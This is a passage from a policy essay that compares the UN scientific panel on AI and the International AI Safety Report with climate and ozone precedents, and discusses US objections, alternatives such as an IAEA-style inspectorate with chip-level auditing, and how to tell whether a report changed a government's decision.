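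The UN nevertheless chose something close to the radiation model. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel, while richer ones fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting panel covers a broad range of civilian AI issues, and scientists control the text of its reports. Pouget and colleagues had recommended the broad scope but warned that combining it with scientists' control might dilute the content on risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The preliminary report contains clear warnings about catastrophe, so the fear of dilution looks exaggerated so far, but the doubt about legitimacy remains.

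Approving the text would not necessarily have committed governments to the findings. The United States took part in IPCC approvals for decades and still left the IPCC. It also helped commission the Safety Report at Bletchley and backed the first edition, but declined to back the next after a change of government. The Stern Review of 2006, on the economics of climate change, became influential at the UN although only the British government had commissioned it. Taking part seems to help, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for lasting trust. For frontier risk, where a delay of several years would make the findings useless, leaving approval to the experts is probably the better choice.

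### Climate, ozone and binding rules

The IPCC has produced six full assessments since 1988, but these alone have not led all the main polluters to make lasting, binding emission cuts. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding cuts only for developed countries, and the United States never ratified it. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each government chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it.

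The ozone treaties are the more encouraging precedent. International teams of scientists assessed the damage to the ozone layer while governments negotiated, and in 1987 the Montreal Protocol set binding limits on the chemicals responsible. The treaty required regular scientific assessments, and its parties began tightening the limits in 1990. Haas found that the ozone experts had framed the debate and identified specific policies for governments to adopt.

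| | Ozone | Climate | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of the problem | A small number of chemical makers | Energy, farming and industry everywhere | A handful of developers |
| Substitutes | Industry could develop them | Available for many uses, at a cost | Less capable models |
| Cost of restraint to leading states | Low | High | High, if a lead is valuable |
| Expert view of the danger | Strong theory, improving measurements | Strong agreement on the cause | Sharp disagreement about severe risks |

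The Montreal Protocol succeeded only partly because of its scientific assessments. Few companies made the ozone-depleting chemicals, substitutes were within reach, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Velasco and colleagues attribute part of the treaty's success to its clearly defined scope. The assessments probably helped as much as they did because the other obstacles were small.

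Frontier AI has few producers, as ozone-depleting chemicals did, which would make a rule easier to enforce. But restraint would require large sacrifices, as it does with climate change, and the rivalry over military and economic power may make them harder to accept. An assessment alone is therefore unlikely to produce a binding limit, but it could help governments write one quickly if an accident or a change in relations between Washington and Beijing made them willing.

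Both AI bodies also avoid recommending policies, so they cannot do everything the ozone experts did. They could still estimate how much different safeguards would reduce a risk and let governments choose among them.

Without such comparisons, readers can choose which parts of the same findings to emphasise. Ressa summarised the UN panel's conclusions as "The pace is not slowing; the power is concentrating; and control is not guaranteed." Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) praised the panel's attention to developing countries and mentioned its recognition of Chinese open models. Both readings are fair, but they suggest quite different priorities for a negotiation.

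### The American objection to a UN role

When the General Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" and said the UN had neither the mandate nor the competence for it, AP reported. She said the United States would not give up authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that the UN had chosen the members in a "non-transparent way".

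The charge of overreach would be stronger if the panel were a regulator, but it cannot order a government or company to do anything, and its reports are not allowed to prescribe policy. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) described the UN's new AI bodies as "mostly powerless", though able to set agendas.

Washington may dislike the panel's role in setting the agenda. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, developing countries replied to the American objection by calling for "comprehensive international frameworks", and Spain argued that AI requires rules that no state can build alone. In these replies, the countries defended global governance more than an independent panel, which gives the United States some reason to think that supporters see the panel as a step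 towards rules.

Authoritarian governments cannot control the text through two Chinese members and one Russian out of 40, because it needs broad agreement. The preliminary report also warns that concentrated AI power could "enable authoritarian capture", which an authoritarian government would be unlikely to add. The worry about authoritarian influence is still reasonable in principle, and Ukraine abstained because one of the members is a Russian expert.

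Guterres answered the complaint about transparency by saying that three UN bodies had independently reviewed the candidates. The UN could answer it better by publishing the criteria and explaining how the reviewers applied them.

### Alternatives to a panel

Lovelace said that the United States would support cooperation among "like-minded nations". A body of leading AI states would have one great advantage over a panel, which is that its members could order their own companies to hand over evidence. But it would need to include China to cover the frontier, and "like-minded" seems to exclude China. If China joined, the two main members, China and the United States, would have to show each other what their best systems can do.

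Joint testing by safety institutes would address a different weakness of a panel, which can only review tests that someone has already run. Haas thought that experts gain lasting influence when they hold positions inside governments, as the institutes' staff already do. But those positions also expose them to political orders, as when the American institute was told to resist foreign regulation. The institutes' network still has only ten members and does not include China.

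Pouget and colleagues considered the network, the OECD and the International Science Council, a global group of scientific bodies, as permanent hosts for the Safety Report, but none was ideal. The OECD has long experience producing yearly expert reports, but its 38 members are mostly rich countries and normally decide by consensus. The science council is more inclusive and independent, but it often raises money project by project. Britain still provides the secretariat, so a future British government could end the Safety Report by withdrawing support.

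The most ambitious alternative is an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons. Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University describes one in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. It would help countries gain access to AI and check that developers follow agreed safeguards. Countries that refused could lose access to advanced chips. Belfield thinks this is feasible because training a frontier model takes huge, visible data centres, and many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies.

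One method of inspection would not reveal what a company is computing. An auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that is busy with an unreported training run will fail to answer in time. If a tenth of a data centre's chips were secretly busy and the auditor challenged 30, the chance of catching at least one would be about 96 percent, assuming every busy chip failed. The method would not find an undeclared data centre. It would also be much less useful, as Belfield admits, if developers learned to train dangerous models with far less computing power.

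Belfield expected an inspectorate to grow in stages. Institutes would test models and develop their network, the summits would agree safeguards, and inspectors would then check compliance. The testing and the network exist, but the summits turned to other topics before agreeing any safeguards, so an inspectorate would have no rules to enforce yet. It would also do a different job from a scientific panel, and the governments designing it would still need an assessment of which capabilities to limit.

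### Which objections the two bodies have met

| Objection | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| It will be too slow | Largely met, through updates | Partly met; its briefs are still to come |
| It cannot see company data | Not met | Not met |
| Experts disagree | Met, by describing rival views | Partly met, because findings needed broad consensus |
| Governments will dilute or block it | Met | Met |
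| Governments will not feel bound by it | Not met | Not met |
| Risk and development will compete for space | Met | Not met within one report |

Bengio's team recently responded to the last objection by narrowing the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article published by the OECD, had supported a similar split between a fast body for extreme risks and a slower UN process for wider policy questions. The two bodies now cover both agendas, but governments are not deeply involved in either, although their involvement was meant to give the UN process its authority.

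The UN panel also has to settle its own rules. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted what Oweke calls a vague resolution, which did not say how the panel would set its procedures. At the IPCC, a meeting of all member governments sets the procedures, including the conflict-of-interest policy. Such a policy matters for the UN panel because four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. The panel needs their knowledge, but readers should be able to see when they recuse themselves.

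### What would show that a report changed a decision

There appears to be no public case yet of either body changing a government's decision. A citation alone would not show this, because governments often cite reports to support what they already planned to do.

The studies in Haas's collection used a better method. They compared what policymakers believed and did before and after experts became involved, and compared countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not. For AI, a researcher would look for a government that recorded a plan on a known date, later received a finding that counted against it, and then changed the plan. The researcher would need internal papers or officials' testimony linking the change to the finding, and would have to show that other causes, such as an election or pressure from an ally, were unlikely.

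Suppose a health ministry plans to let a chatbot advise patients without supervision. The UN panel reports that such systems make dangerous errors in the country's main language, and the ministry's minutes show that officials then added a nurse to check the advice. If a neighbouring ministry with the same plan never read the report and let its chatbot run unsupervised, there would be a fairly strong case that the report influenced the first ministry.

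Evidence that assessments affect decisions about frontier risk will be harder to find, since those decisions are rarer and often secret. The Geneva summit in June 2027 may provide some. If the first Swiss draft leaves out loss of control and a later one includes it after governments cite either body's findings in their comments, the assessment will have affected the text. Stronger evidence would be a government acting against its own interests, such as by delaying a domestic company's model because of a risk that one of the reports had identified.
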